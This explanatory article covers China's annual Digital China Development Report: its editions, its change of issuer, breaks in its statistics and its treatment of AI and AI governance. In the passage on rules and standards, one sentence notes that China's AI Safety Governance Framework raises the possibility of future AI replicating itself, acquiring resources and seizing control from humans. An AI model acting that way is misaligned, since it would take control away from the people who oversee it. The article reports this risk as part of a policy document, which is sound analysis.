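# The Digital China Development Report: China's annual official account of its digital economy and AI

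## What is the Digital China Development Report, and who issues it?

The Digital China Development Report (数字中国发展报告) is the Chinese government's yearly account of the country's digital development. It covers telecoms networks and data centres, data, the digital economy, artificial intelligence (AI), online public services and digital regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the earlier editions. The report now comes from the National Data Administration (NDA), an agency set up in October 2023 to plan digital development and data policy. Officials normally present a new edition at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province, and the full text comes out some weeks later. An edition takes its name from the year it describes, so the 2025 edition came out in 2026.

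The report mostly compiles other bodies' numbers. In the 2024 edition, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the footnotes credit most figures to ministries and state research institutes. A few come from outside the government, such as patent counts from the World Intellectual Property Organization and bandwidth figures from the research firm TeleGeography. The report is an official self-assessment, since the agency in charge of the programme writes it. It does admit problems, and the CAC's 2018 edition listed weak innovation and uneven regional development among them, according to the People's Daily reporters Yan, Li and Zhong (2019) in *我国网民规模达8.29亿 北京广东等位列信息化发展前列*.

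### Digital China and the Fuzhou summit

Digital China is the national programme to apply digital technology across the economy, government, culture, society and environmental protection. Chinese leaders gave it that name in 2015. Its forerunner was "Digital Fujian", a provincial project that President Xi Jinping launched in 2000 when he worked there, according to his letter to the first summit, which appears in China Electronics News's *敏锐抓住信息化发展历史机遇 自主创新推进网络强国建设* (2018). That history probably explains why the summit takes place in Fuzhou.

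Officials still quote the same letter to explain the programme's purpose. Xi wrote that China should use "informatization" (信息化), the official word for the spread of information technology through the economy and the state, to create new drivers of growth. The CAC repeated the sentence in the 2021 edition, *数字中国发展报告（2021年）* (2022), and the NDA opened the main text of the 2024 edition with it.

According to the CAC's 2021 edition, Digital China first appeared in a programmatic document of the Party and state in 2017, in the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress. The 14th Five-Year Plan devoted a separate part to it in 2021. In February 2023, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for the whole programme. The Fujian Provincial Government (2025) summarises the goals as "important progress" by 2025 and a place at the global forefront of digital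 development by 2035.

The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Fujian government hosted the first summit on 22 April 2018, according to China Electronics News's *数字中国如何建设，大咖这么说* (2018). The summit is now part policy launch and part trade fair. The ninth, on 29 and 30 April 2026, included more than 50 discussion and exchange activities, an innovation contest, an exhibition zone and over 100 special events, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026). Twelve ministries and agencies, including the CAC, presented more than 30 policies, reports and standards there. The report was one of these, though the provincial government featured it most prominently, together with the Digital China Development Index, a composite score that the NDA's research institute compiles.

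### The editions from 2017 to 2025

The CAC released the first edition, for 2017, to an audience of about 800 at the main forum of the first summit, according to *首届数字中国建设峰会在福州举行* by the Xinhua reporters Zhu and Huang (2018). It released the second the same way on 6 May 2019. Both titles included the word 建设 ("building" or "construction"), which today's title omits. Chen (2019) gives the 2018 edition's full title in *《数字中国建设发展报告(2018年)》发布*.

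The 2019 edition differs in title and timing. The CAC called it a report on the "progress" (进程) of Digital China and published it before the summit. Huanqiu's long summary, *国家网信办发布《数字中国建设发展进程报告(2019年)》*, is dated 10 September 2020, and the third summit took place in Fuzhou that October. China Electronics News's summit coverage, *拥抱数字新时代* (2020), repeats the CAC's estimate from the report that the digital economy was worth 35.8 trillion yuan, or 36.2% of gross domestic product (GDP).

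The CAC resumed summit launches with the 2020 edition, which it released at the fourth summit. China Daily's *Digital economy key for nation's development* (2021) describes that summit's opening on 25 April 2021. From this edition on, the report is usually cited by its shorter, current title.

The release date of the 2021 edition has to be inferred from several sources. Ma and Hu (2022), in *China's digital economy hits $6.77t in 2021*, quoted a "new report" from the fifth summit, which opened on 23 July 2022. Another posting of the story, China Daily's *China's digital economy hits $6.77t in 2021*, includes a count of 608 million active users of IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. The CAC's 2021 edition gives the same count, so it was almost certainly the report quoted. Its cover is dated July 2022, yet on 16 August dahe.cn's *Henan's Digital Infrastructure Ranks at the Forefront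 of China in 2021* (2022) still described the release as recent. A cover date is therefore only a rough guide to when the public could read the full text.

| Edition | Title | Issuer | At the summit | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 数字中国建设发展报告（2017年） | CAC | 22 April 2018 | Date not established |
| 2018 | 数字中国建设发展报告（2018年） | CAC | 6 May 2019 | Date not established |
| 2019 | 数字中国建设发展进程报告（2019年） | CAC | Figures repeated in October 2020 | Summary out by 10 September 2020 |
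| 2020 | 数字中国发展报告（2020年） | CAC | April 2021 (summit opened on the 25th) | Date not established |
| 2021 | 数字中国发展报告（2021年） | CAC | July 2022 (summit opened on the 23rd) | Cover date July 2022; out by 16 August |
| 2022 | 数字中国发展报告（2022年） | CAC | April 2023 | Cover date April 2023 |
| 2023 | 数字中国发展报告（2023年） | NDA | May 2024 | Date not established |
| 2024 | 数字中国发展报告（2024年） | NDA | Late April 2025 | Cover date May 2025 |
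| 2025 | 数字中国发展报告（2025年） | NDA | 29 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |

The NDA presented the 2025 edition on 29 April 2026 and published the full text forty days later, on 8 June, as Xinhua's Gao (2026) reported in *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布*. The gap matters to anyone who uses press coverage, because news stories published between those dates could draw only on what officials had chosen to announce.

### From the CAC to the NDA

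The last edition from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) covers 2022. Its cover is dated April 2023, six months before the government set up the National Data Administration (NDA). The 2023 edition, published in 2024, counts as the NDA's first, and the 2024 edition has the NDA's name on its cover. The CAC still supplies some of the content, such as the number of generative AI services registered with it.

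The grading of provinces disappeared between the 2022 and 2024 editions. The CAC had graded them in several editions, in a slightly different way each time. The 2018 edition ranked the top ten, led by Beijing, Guangdong and Jiangsu, on a weighted index. Chen describes the index as covering information services, the information technology industry, the digitalisation of other industries, infrastructure, cybersecurity and the general environment for development. The next year's edition listed ten leading provinces and cities alphabetically, so readers couldn't tell which came first. The 2021 edition also graded provinces by field, and dahe.cn, a news site in Henan, reported that the province was in the top group for digital infrastructure.

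The provincial ranking returned in the 2022 edition, *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023), with Zhejiang first and Beijing second. The CAC based the scores on data from government departments and other institutions and on an online questionnaire. It also devoted a separate chapter and annex to the questionnaire, and reported that participants felt a growing sense of gain, happiness and security from Digital China. An online questionnaire reaches only people who are already online, so it is poor evidence about people left out of digital services. The contents list of the 2024 edition includes neither a provincial evaluation nor a survey chapter.

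### The CAC's separate report

The CAC still publishes an annual report. In July 2026 it released a National Informatization Development Report (国家信息化发展报告) for 2025, seven weeks after the NDA published the full text of its Digital China report for the same year. "Informatization" is an older CAC term. The CAC had described the 2019 edition of the Digital China report as a review of "informatization" across regions and departments, and had measured progress against the national informatization plan for 2016 to 2020. The NDA seems to have taken over the Digital China name while the CAC continued to cover the subject under its earlier label.

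The headline figures of the two reports for 2025 hardly meet. Those in CCTV News's *2025年我国数字产业收入39.6万亿元* (2026), on the CAC's report, concern the economy and the networks:

- The core industries of the digital economy, meaning those that make digital products or services or depend wholly on digital technology or data, produced more than 10.5% of GDP.
- Digital industry revenue was 39.6 trillion yuan, up 8.8%, and residents' digital consumption was 25.3 trillion yuan, up 8.7%.
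- China had 4.838 million 5G base stations and 869 million active IPv6 users, and two thirds of its prefecture-level cities met the national standard for gigabit broadband.

Gao highlighted figures on computing capacity and the use of AI from the NDA's edition. China had 13.73 million standard server racks in use and 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", the official term for capacity built for AI. (One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second, measured here in a 16-bit number format.) Internet users numbered 1.125 billion, or 80.1% of the population, and 457 million people used AI to answer questions.

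This contrast reflects the news summaries more than the scope of the reports. In the 2024 edition, the NDA had already covered several items that the CAC led with a year later: the core industries' share of GDP (about 10%), digital industry revenue (35 trillion yuan), 5G base stations (4.251 million) and IPv6 users (823 million). The two agencies cover much of the same material, so a reader can partly check one against the other.

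The revenue figures are inconsistent. The NDA reported 35 trillion yuan for 2024 and the CAC reported 39.6 trillion for 2025, a rise of 13%, but the CAC gives the growth rate as 8.8%. That rate implies a 2024 total of about 36.4 trillion. Either the 2024 total was revised, or the two totals cover different sets of companies.

### The "2522" framework and the report's structure

The February 2023 plan sorts Digital China into eleven items under four heads, and officials call the scheme "2522" after the number of items under each:

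- **Two foundations:** digital infrastructure and data resources.
- **Five fields** in which digital technology is to take hold: the economy, government, culture, society and "ecological civilisation", the official term for environmental protection and sustainable development.
- **Two capabilities:** technological innovation and digital security.
- **Two environments:** governance at home and cooperation abroad.

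Before the plan, the CAC used a looser list. Its summary of the 2021 edition covers infrastructure, technology, the economy, government, society, the development environment and international cooperation, with no separate categories for culture or ecology.

The 2022 edition, which came out two months after the plan, uses the same scheme. Its first eleven chapters cover the plan's eleven items in order, in four parts that match the four heads. The provincial scores also follow the framework, with an added criterion for how well each province had organised the work. This makes the report very broad. The chapter on culture gives the number of people who read digital books and periodicals (530 million), the one on society gives the number of remote medical consultations (more than 26.7 million in the year), and the one on ecology lists greenhouse gas monitoring stations.

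The NDA kept the eleven items but moved them around:

| The plan | 2022 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two foundations | Part 1 | Part 1, with innovation and digital literacy added | "Development foundations" |
| Five fields | Part 2 | Part 2 | "Enabling effects" |
| Two capabilities | Part 3 | Innovation in part 1, security in part 3 | No part of their own |
| Two environments | Part 4 | Governance in part 3, cooperation abroad in part 4 | "Development environment" |
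| Outside the framework | Part 5: provincial scores and survey; part 6: outlook | Part 5: outlook | Outlook for 2026 |

Technological innovation moved the most, from page 26 in the 2022 edition, after the chapter on ecology, to page 1 in the 2024 edition, where its first subject is Chinese AI. Digital literacy, which had been a subsection of the chapter on society, became a separate foundation. Coverage of the digital economy grew from about four pages to eleven, and coverage of international cooperation grew from three to six.

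According to Gao, the NDA reduced the main parts to three for the 2025 edition (foundations, effects and environment), followed by an outlook. The five fields still fit under "effects", as they did under the plan's second heading. Security, which shared the plan's third heading with innovation, no longer appears in the title of any main part.

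## What do its figures on infrastructure, data and the economy measure, and can they be compared across years?

Readers can compare the report's headline figures only over a few years at a time. The basis for the data output and digital economy figures changed between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when the NDA took over the report. The basis for the computing power figure changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

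| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 180 EFLOPS in total | 230 EFLOPS in total, 70 of it intelligent | 280 EFLOPS in total, 90 of it intelligent (FP32) | 1,590 EFLOPS, intelligent only (FP16) | 2024 to 2025 |
| Data output | 8.1 ZB | 32.85 ZB | 41.06 ZB | 52.26 ZB | 2022 to 2023 |
| Digital economy | 50.2 trillion yuan, 41.5% of GDP (broad measure) | About 10% of GDP (core industries) | About 10% of GDP (core industries) | Over 10.5% of GDP (core industries) | 2022 to 2023 |
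| Development index | About 124 (derived) | About 136 (derived) | 150.51 | 170.1 | None known |

One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. A zettabyte (ZB) is about a trillion gigabytes. The FP32 format stores each number in 32 bits, and FP16 stores each in 16.

### Where the figures come from

All but one of the 2024 edition's 80 footnotes credit a source. Fifteen cite the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for figures such as the number of 5G base stations and digital companies' revenue. Nine cite a statistical report by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which surveys internet use. Seven cite news outlets. For example, the count of more than 12 million people who have gone to the countryside to start businesses comes from the People's Political Consultative Daily.

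The report's figures come from many sources, but growth rates provide a simple way to check them. Dividing a year's total by one plus its growth rate should give the total in the previous edition. For online retail sales, the totals don't match. The NDA reported 15.52 trillion yuan for 2024, up 7.2%, which implies 14.48 trillion for 2023. But its 2023 edition, *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), gave 15.42 trillion, and on that base sales grew by less than 1%. Statisticians probably revised the 2023 total or changed what they counted, but the 2024 edition doesn't mention either change.

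The choice of base year can also hide a recent change. In the 2024 edition, the NDA wrote that the gap between urban and rural internet access had narrowed from 23.7 percentage points in 2021 to 17.9. But it had put the gap at 16.8 points in the 2023 edition, so on CNNIC's figures the gap widened in the most recent year.

### Computing power

The computing power totals for 2022 to 2024 look like one series. The CAC's 2022 edition gives over 180 EFLOPS, and the NDA's 2023 and 2024 editions give 230 and 280. All three totals cover every kind of computing. Only the 2024 edition states the number format, FP32, but growth of roughly 28% and then 22% doesn't suggest that the format changed.

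The 2025 figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) is almost six times the 2024 total, but it covers only intelligent computing power, and the format is FP16, as Gao reported. The closest figure is therefore the 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power in the NDA's data survey for 2024. Compared with that figure, the apparent rise is nearly eighteenfold.

Much of that rise comes from the change of format. A 16-bit number takes up half the space of a 32-bit one, so a chip can usually process more of them per second. If every chip ran twice as fast in FP16, the 90 EFLOPS would become 180, and the 2025 figure would still be almost nine times as large. But many AI chips have circuits built for low-precision arithmetic that make them far more than twice as fast in FP16, and the ratio varies by chip. Nobody can work out the real growth from the published totals without knowing the mix of chips.

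In August 2025, the NDA's head, Liu Liehong, put mid-year intelligent computing power at 780,000 PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). That was already more than eight times the figure for the previous December, which is also hard to explain by construction alone. The total then doubled by the end of the year. Some of this growth is surely real, since the number of standard server racks rose by about half in 2025, from just over 9 million to 13.73 million. But the label for the rack count also changed, from racks in "computing centres" to racks in "computing facilities", which may include more sites.

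The claim that China ranks second in the world in computing power has also changed. The CAC applied it to total computing power in 2022, and the NDA did the same in 2023. In the 2024 edition the NDA wrote only that China was among the leaders, and for 2025 it claimed second place in intelligent computing power. The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions give no totals for other countries, so readers can't tell how far China is behind the leader or ahead of the third country.

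The TOP500, an international list of the most powerful supercomputers, is the closest thing to an outside check in these editions. The CAC counted 162 Chinese machines on it in 2022, the most of any country. In 2023 the NDA counted 104, compared with 161 American ones, and the 2024 edition omits the list. The 2023 count is consistent with a claim to second place, but it is weak evidence about AI capacity because the list ranks individual supercomputers, and only those whose operators choose to submit them.

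The state can direct only a small part of this capacity. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule work on 110,000 PFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7% of the 1.59 million, assuming both figures use the same format. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB*, gave slightly earlier figures of 857,000 PFLOPS monitored and 96,000 available for scheduling. The 7% shows how far the government has got in pooling capacity across sites. It isn't a utilisation rate, because companies may be using the other 93% themselves.

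### Data output and the National Data Resource Survey

From 2023 onwards, the annual totals for data output match the reported growth rates. The 2024 total of 41.06 ZB, up 25%, implies about 32.85 ZB for 2023, which is the figure the NDA had reported. The 2025 total of 52.26 ZB, up 27.28%, implies the reported 41.06 ZB for 2024.

The break in the data production series comes one year earlier, between the figures first published for 2022 and 2023. Xinhua's *China reports production of 32.85 ZB of data in 2023* (2024) gives growth of 22.44%, which implies 26.83 ZB for 2022. The CAC had reported 8.1 ZB for 2022, less than a third as much. The NDA's later survey report charts the higher figure for 2022 and does not mention the old one.

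The source had changed. The CAC took its 8.1 ZB from two state research institutes, while the NDA's 2023 edition used the total from a new national survey of data resources. The NDA and three other agencies launched the survey in February 2024, and a government research centre carried it out. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center's *全国数据资源调查报告（2023年）* (2024), which reports the first results, argues in its foreword that changes in how China produces, trades and uses data called for a new method and new indicators. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from a wider definition and how much from better coverage.

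The NDA defines data output broadly, as all data that people and machines create, copy, capture or consume in a year, so the same video can count many times. Very little of this data is kept. New storage in 2024 came to 1.15 ZB, under 3% of output. Most of the data doesn't cross the internet either, as mobile and fixed-line traffic in the 2024 edition adds up to about 2.2 ZB, or about 5% of output. CGTN's *China's data output reaches 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026) puts output at nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all the country's computing centres. The headline figure therefore measures activity and is a poor guide to how much useful data China holds.

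The series for stored data also has a break between 2022 and 2023. The CAC reported 724.5 exabytes (0.72 ZB) for 2022, and the NDA reported 1.73 ZB for 2023. The 2023 edition also puts national storage capacity at about 1.2 ZB, which is less than the amount of data it reports as stored. This is probably because the capacity figure covers only data centres, while the survey of stored data also counts data on company, government and personal devices.

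The survey's totals are estimates from a sample. For 2024 the survey team collected about 14,400 valid responses, 14,079 of them from companies. It split companies into large, medium and small, sampled each group separately, and scaled up by the number of companies in each. About 42% of the companies in the sample were data technology firms, which probably handle more data than most. The total could be too high unless the team corrected for this as well as for company size. The survey report gives no margin of error.

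Companies produced about nine tenths of the increase in data production in 2025, according to Liu's *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (2026). Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) reported that system software and AI generated 26.92 ZB, just over half the total, and overtook connected devices such as sensors for the first time. AI's share of this may be small. According to Liu, only about 0.2 ZB of data went into training and running AI models, though this figure excludes what the models produced.

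China's share of world data output is even harder to compare over time. The CAC gave 10.5% for 2022, and the survey gives 27.44% for 2025. These shares imply world totals of about 77 ZB and 190 ZB. But dividing the revised Chinese figure for 2022 by the old world total gives a share of 35% for that year, which would turn the apparent rise into a fall. The world total probably needs revising as well, so neither trend is reliable.

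### Two measures of the digital economy

The CAC's editions led with the broad measure, which adds the output that digital technology is estimated to contribute in all other industries. The figure of 50.2 trillion yuan for 2022 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2023年）* (2023) divides it into 9.2 trillion from digital industries and 41 trillion from the use of digital technology elsewhere. So more than four fifths of the total depends on judgements such as how much of a restaurant's output to credit to its ordering app. CAICT put the digital share at 44.7% in services, 24% in industry and 10.5% in agriculture.

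In the 2023 edition, the NDA switched to measuring only the core industries. It estimated their value added at more than 12 trillion yuan, about 10% of GDP, and credited the National Bureau of Statistics. The fall from 41.5% to about 10% is due entirely to the change of measure.

The core measure involves less guesswork, but the NDA gives only approximate figures for it. The share was "about 10%" in both 2023 and 2024, and Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) gives "more than 10.5%" for 2025. These figures are too imprecise to calculate how fast the share is growing, which makes it hard to track progress toward the 12.5% target the government has now set.

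CAICT's figure for digital industries in 2022 was 9.2 trillion yuan, or about 7.6% of GDP, well below the official figure of about 10% for the core industries a year later. The two figures must cover different sets of industries, so a reader can't get from one measure to the other by subtraction. The 35 trillion yuan in the 2024 edition is digital industry revenue, not value added, so it shouldn't be expressed as a share of GDP. Revenue counts the same component each time it changes hands, while value added leaves out what a company buys from others.

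The broad measure is still used outside the report. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) puts it at 59.2 trillion yuan, or 43.8% of GDP, for 2024. In December 2025, according to Gao, Liu Liehong expected the digital economy to reach 49 trillion yuan that year, about 35% of GDP. He must have used a different estimate, because 49 trillion yuan is less than CAICT's figure for 2022. Officials and state researchers can therefore describe the digital economy as roughly a tenth, a third or more than two fifths of China's economy, depending on the measure.

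### The Digital China Development Index

The NDA's research institute compiles the index from 10 primary and 47 secondary indicators. The index stood at 150.51 for 2024, up 10.65%, according to Xinhua's *Development index shows China's digital push is gaining speed* (2025). The score for 2025 was 170.1, up 12.99%, which is consistent with the 2024 score. The reported growth rates, including 10.1% for 2023, imply scores of about 136 for 2023 and 124 for 2022. At a similar pace, the index would have stood at 100 in about 2020, so that is a reasonable guess at the base year, though the announcements don't state one.

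They also do not give the weights or the full list of indicators, and the choice of indicators can decide the result. Zhang and Xu (2024), in *数字经济相关指数和指标体系研究*, reviewed 15 Chinese and foreign digital economy indices and found that their results differed markedly, which they attributed to different views of what the digital economy is. They also noted that China had no authoritative official index at the time.

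Within the index, infrastructure rose fastest in 2024, by 17.55%, followed by digital technology at 13.56%. Xinhua lists data output among the notable indicators, so the index rises partly with the volume of data produced. If computing power is another indicator, the switch to FP16 could have inflated the 2025 score unless the institute adjusted for it. Until the institute publishes its method, the index adds little to the figures that go into it.

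### Provincial rankings

The report stopped ranking provinces when its issuer changed, since the contents list of the 2023 edition has no provincial evaluation. Zhejiang and Beijing led the last ranking, for 2022, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shanghai, Fujian, Shandong, Tianjin, Chongqing and Hubei.

The CAC published more about this ranking than the NDA's institute has about its index, but not enough for anyone to reproduce it. A table lists 5 primary and 14 secondary indicators and what each one covers, but gives no weights or scores. Four items, including the number of people registered for online government services, used 2021 data because the 2022 figures weren't out. The table marks several others, even research staffing and spending in the technology industry, as drawing on the CAC's online questionnaire, which received more than 180,000 valid responses. Zhejiang also comes first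 in nearly all the regional lists in the questionnaire's annex, but these lists don't independently confirm the ranking, because the questionnaire answers were used to produce it.

The NDA still compares provinces on single measures. In the 2024 edition it named the ten with the highest digital industry revenue, led by Guangdong, Jiangsu and Beijing. The ten together earned 81.5% of the national total and accounted for 99.5% of its growth. The data survey for the same year found that six provinces produced 57.45% of the country's data.

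## What does the report say about AI and its governance?

AI was a minor subject in the 2022 edition. The CAC listed it between integrated circuits and high-performance computing as a field where China had made "important progress", and gave AI chips and development frameworks a single sentence. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, appeared only in the outlook chapter. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about five months before the edition came out, and the CAC treated the technology mainly as a source of problems. It wrote that generative AI, Web3, quantum computing and satellite communications were worsening privacy leaks, misuse and "value infiltration" (价值渗透), and posed severe challenges for labour markets and regulators.

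Two years later, the NDA opened the first chapter of the 2024 edition with the "rise" of Chinese AI. It praised private companies that had trained high-performing models cheaply and then released the parameters so that others could build on them. It didn't name the companies, but DeepSeek fits the description, and the passage's footnote credits the science bureau of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city. AI also comes up in the sections on factories, finance, government services and tourism.

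The 2025 edition shifted its emphasis towards agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Qiu (2026), in *2025年数字中国发展指数达170.1*, the NDA wrote that agents were rapidly increasing the use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

Several of the AI figures look like continuous series, but only those for filings and users clearly are.

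| Measure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Source of the 2024 figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services filed with the CAC | 302 | 748 | CAC | Yes |
| Generative AI users | 249 million | 602 million | CNNIC | Probably |
| Core AI industry | Nearly 600 billion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion yuan | CNNIC | Doubtful |
| China's share of patents | 61.5% of generative AI patents published in 2024 | 60% of all AI patents | World Intellectual Property Organization | No |
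| High-quality datasets | No total | Over 110,000 | None | No |

### Filings and users

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from February 2024 explains what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Providers or outside assessors check samples of the training data and of the model's answers to set questions.

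A filing therefore shows that a service met an entry requirement that is mostly about content. It isn't a safety rating. The totals don't include test scores or the number of applications the CAC rejected, and they don't show whether anyone tested a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. They also count services, so they don't show how many separate models China has.

The annual figures add up. The NDA reported 238 new filings in 2024, which leaves 64 of that year's total of 302 from earlier years. CCPIT gives 446 new filings for 2025, which brings the total to 748. Either no filed service was withdrawn in 2025, or the total still includes those that were. The second seems more likely in such a crowded market, so 748 is probably the number of services that have ever completed a filing.

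The 2024 edition's figure of 249 million generative AI users comes from CNNIC's 55th survey report. The 2025 figure of 602 million probably comes from CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), which covers generative AI. The reported growth rate of 141.7% is consistent with the two totals. By these figures, the share of the population using generative AI rose from 17.7% to about 43% in a year, and just over half of China's internet users now use it.

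The NDA wrote that one in every 5.6 Chinese people was using AI tools at the end of 2024. But it didn't define a user, so readers can't tell whether someone who tried a chatbot once counts. Besides the 457 million people who used AI to answer questions in 2025, Gao reports that 288 million made images or videos with it and 184 million used it as an everyday assistant. The three groups must overlap, since they add up to more than the total of 602 million users. People under 40 made up 74.6% of all users.

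*2025年我国数字产业收入39.6万亿元 同比增长8.8%* (Guo, 2026) reports that the CAC gave the same totals for filings and users in its own report in July 2026. This isn't an independent check, because the CAC runs the filing system and CNNIC is under the CAC.

### Did the AI industry double in a year?

The NDA put the "core AI industry" at nearly 600 billion yuan for 2024, and Xinhua reported over 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. Together, these figures imply that the industry more than doubled in one year. But the NDA also wrote that the industry had nearly doubled in the four years to 2024, or grown about 19% a year.

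The jump in growth from 19% to more than 100% probably reflects a change in the NDA's source or definition. Demand for AI grew very fast in 2025, so growth well above the old rate is believable, but a rate above 100% is harder to accept. Software revenue grew by 13.2% that year, according to CCTV News's *数字产业收入39.6万亿元！2025年信息化发展成绩单来了* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor Qiu gives a source or definition for the new figure, so readers can't confirm the change from their accounts, and the two totals shouldn't be used to calculate a growth rate.

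The source of the older figure isn't entirely clear either. In the text of the 2024 edition, the NDA credits it to CNNIC's 55th report, but under a chart of the industry's size, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Internet Society of China. The NDA describes an industry that runs from chips and algorithms to data, platforms and applications, but doesn't explain where the "core" ends or whether "scale" (规模) means revenue. If the 2025 figure is revenue, it equals about 3% of the 39.6 trillion yuan that the CAC reported for all digital industries.

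Company counts vary widely with the definition used. The 2024 edition reports more than 4,700 AI companies but 451,700 companies in the "intelligent robot" industry. The second figure comes from the market regulator, which probably counts every company that has registered a relevant line of business. For 2025, Guo gives a much narrower count of just over 140 Chinese makers of complete humanoid robots.

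### Patents

The patent shares in the 2024 and 2025 editions measure different things, so the lower figure in the 2025 edition doesn't show a decline. The 61.5% in the 2024 edition is China's share of generative AI patents newly published in 2024, about 27,000 of 45,000 worldwide, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization. The 60% in the 2025 edition is China's share of the accumulated total of all AI patents, which Xinhua says makes the country the world's largest holder.

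Both figures are good evidence that Chinese companies and universities file a great many AI patents, but weak evidence about who has the best technology. Minor improvements count as much as major inventions, and a newly published patent can be an application that no office has granted yet. Filing habits also differ between countries, and some AI developers keep their methods secret or publish them without seeking a patent.

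International patent applications are a more demanding test, because protection in several countries costs more. The CAC counts those filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an applicant seek protection in many countries through one filing. CCTV News reports that China's share of PCT applications in information technology was nearly 36% in 2025, little changed from 37% in the 2022 edition. That is much lower than the 60%, but the comparison is rough because the CAC's category also includes telecoms, semiconductors and audiovisual technology.

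Downloads of open models are closer to a measure of use than patents are. In the 2024 edition, the NDA wrote that a Chinese model had topped the download rankings of a leading open-source community, and Guo reports that Chinese open-source models ranked first in global downloads in 2025. These downloads show that developers elsewhere choose Chinese models, but not how many use them, because one team or automated system can download the same model many times.

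### Datasets, data labelling and tokens

Coverage of the 2025 edition often mixes its figures with those of the National Data Resource Survey, which was released at the same summit on the same day. The edition itself gives fairly few figures on AI. Qiu lists more than 110,000 "high-quality datasets" and over 85 petabytes (PB, each a million gigabytes) of labelled data. Labelling means adding descriptions that a model can learn from, such as marking a tumour on a scan. The NDA valued the related output at 18.3 billion yuan. Qiu gives no figure for token use and reports only that it was rising quickly.

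The size and growth figures come from the survey. Liu reports the same count of datasets, up 61.13%, and a total volume of more than 908 PB, up 142.58%. These rates imply about 68,000 datasets holding 374 PB a year earlier, so the average dataset grew from roughly 5.5 to 8.3 terabytes. That could reflect more video and sensor data, which take up far more space than text. The increase doesn't show that the data got better, and the figures come with no definition of a "high-quality" dataset. The 2024 edition doesn't define the term either. It names seven cities with official labelling bases and mentions datasets for medicine, industry and education.

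In the survey, 199.48 exabytes (EB, each a thousand petabytes) of data went into AI in 2025. Inference, the running of finished models, accounted for 101.34 EB and overtook training for the first time. The other 98 EB or so went into training, more than a hundred times the volume of all the high-quality datasets. Either developers train mostly on other data, or the survey counts the same data again each time a model reads it. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published totals don't separate them.

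Token use came to about 21,100 trillion for the year, according to Liu. That is roughly 96,000 tokens per day for each of the 602 million users, far more than an ordinary person uses by chatting. Much of the total must therefore come from businesses and automated systems, which fits the NDA's remark about agents. An agent may reread a long document or its own earlier work at every step, using more tokens each time. Token counts are a reasonable guide to how heavily people and companies use AI, but they can rise without a matching rise in useful results.

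### Rules and standards

The 2022 edition covered AI regulation only briefly. The CAC listed its new rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and other content that algorithms generate or alter, alongside rules on user accounts and pop-up windows. It also mentioned a campaign against the abuse of algorithms and the Supreme People's Court's guidance on using AI in the courts.

In the 2024 edition, the NDA wrote that China's system of AI governance had "initially taken shape". Its evidence is a list of documents and committees:

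- **AI Safety Governance Framework:** the first version, which the NDA describes as guidance.
- **Labelling of AI-generated content:** draft measures that regulators had put out for public comment.
- **Security standards:** drafts on the basic requirements for generative AI services and on the data that developers use to train them.
- **Industry standards:** a national guide to AI standards, more than 40 key standards and a new technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

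The NDA doesn't describe what most of these documents contain. It gives only the title of the framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The framework sorts risks into those that come from AI systems themselves and those that come from how people use them. It also raises the possibility that future AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and try to take control from humans.

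The entry on labelling was out of date when the full text appeared. The CAC and three other agencies had issued the final measures in March 2025, two months before the date on the report's cover. The measures, which took effect that September, require labels that users can see or hear, as well as hidden ones in a file's data. The NDA may have left them out because the edition covers 2024, but it included a declaration on AI that China signed at the Paris summit in February 2025.

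The Paris declaration appears in the part on international cooperation, where the NDA presents China as a maker of global AI rules. The agency also says that China actively promoted the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors, but the United States led the drafting.

### Risks and what the report leaves out

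The NDA's most direct warning about AI comes near the end of the 2024 edition, in a list of domestic problems. The NDA wrote that AI risks were becoming entangled with cybersecurity and information security risks, that technical safety risks were growing, and that governing AI had become much harder. It didn't specify the risks or give an example. The CAC had named privacy leaks and misuse in its warning two years earlier.

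The NDA was more specific about economic risks. It feared that a few countries would collect the gains from AI while others became suppliers of raw data. It also admitted that China's domestic computing ecosystem was still immature.

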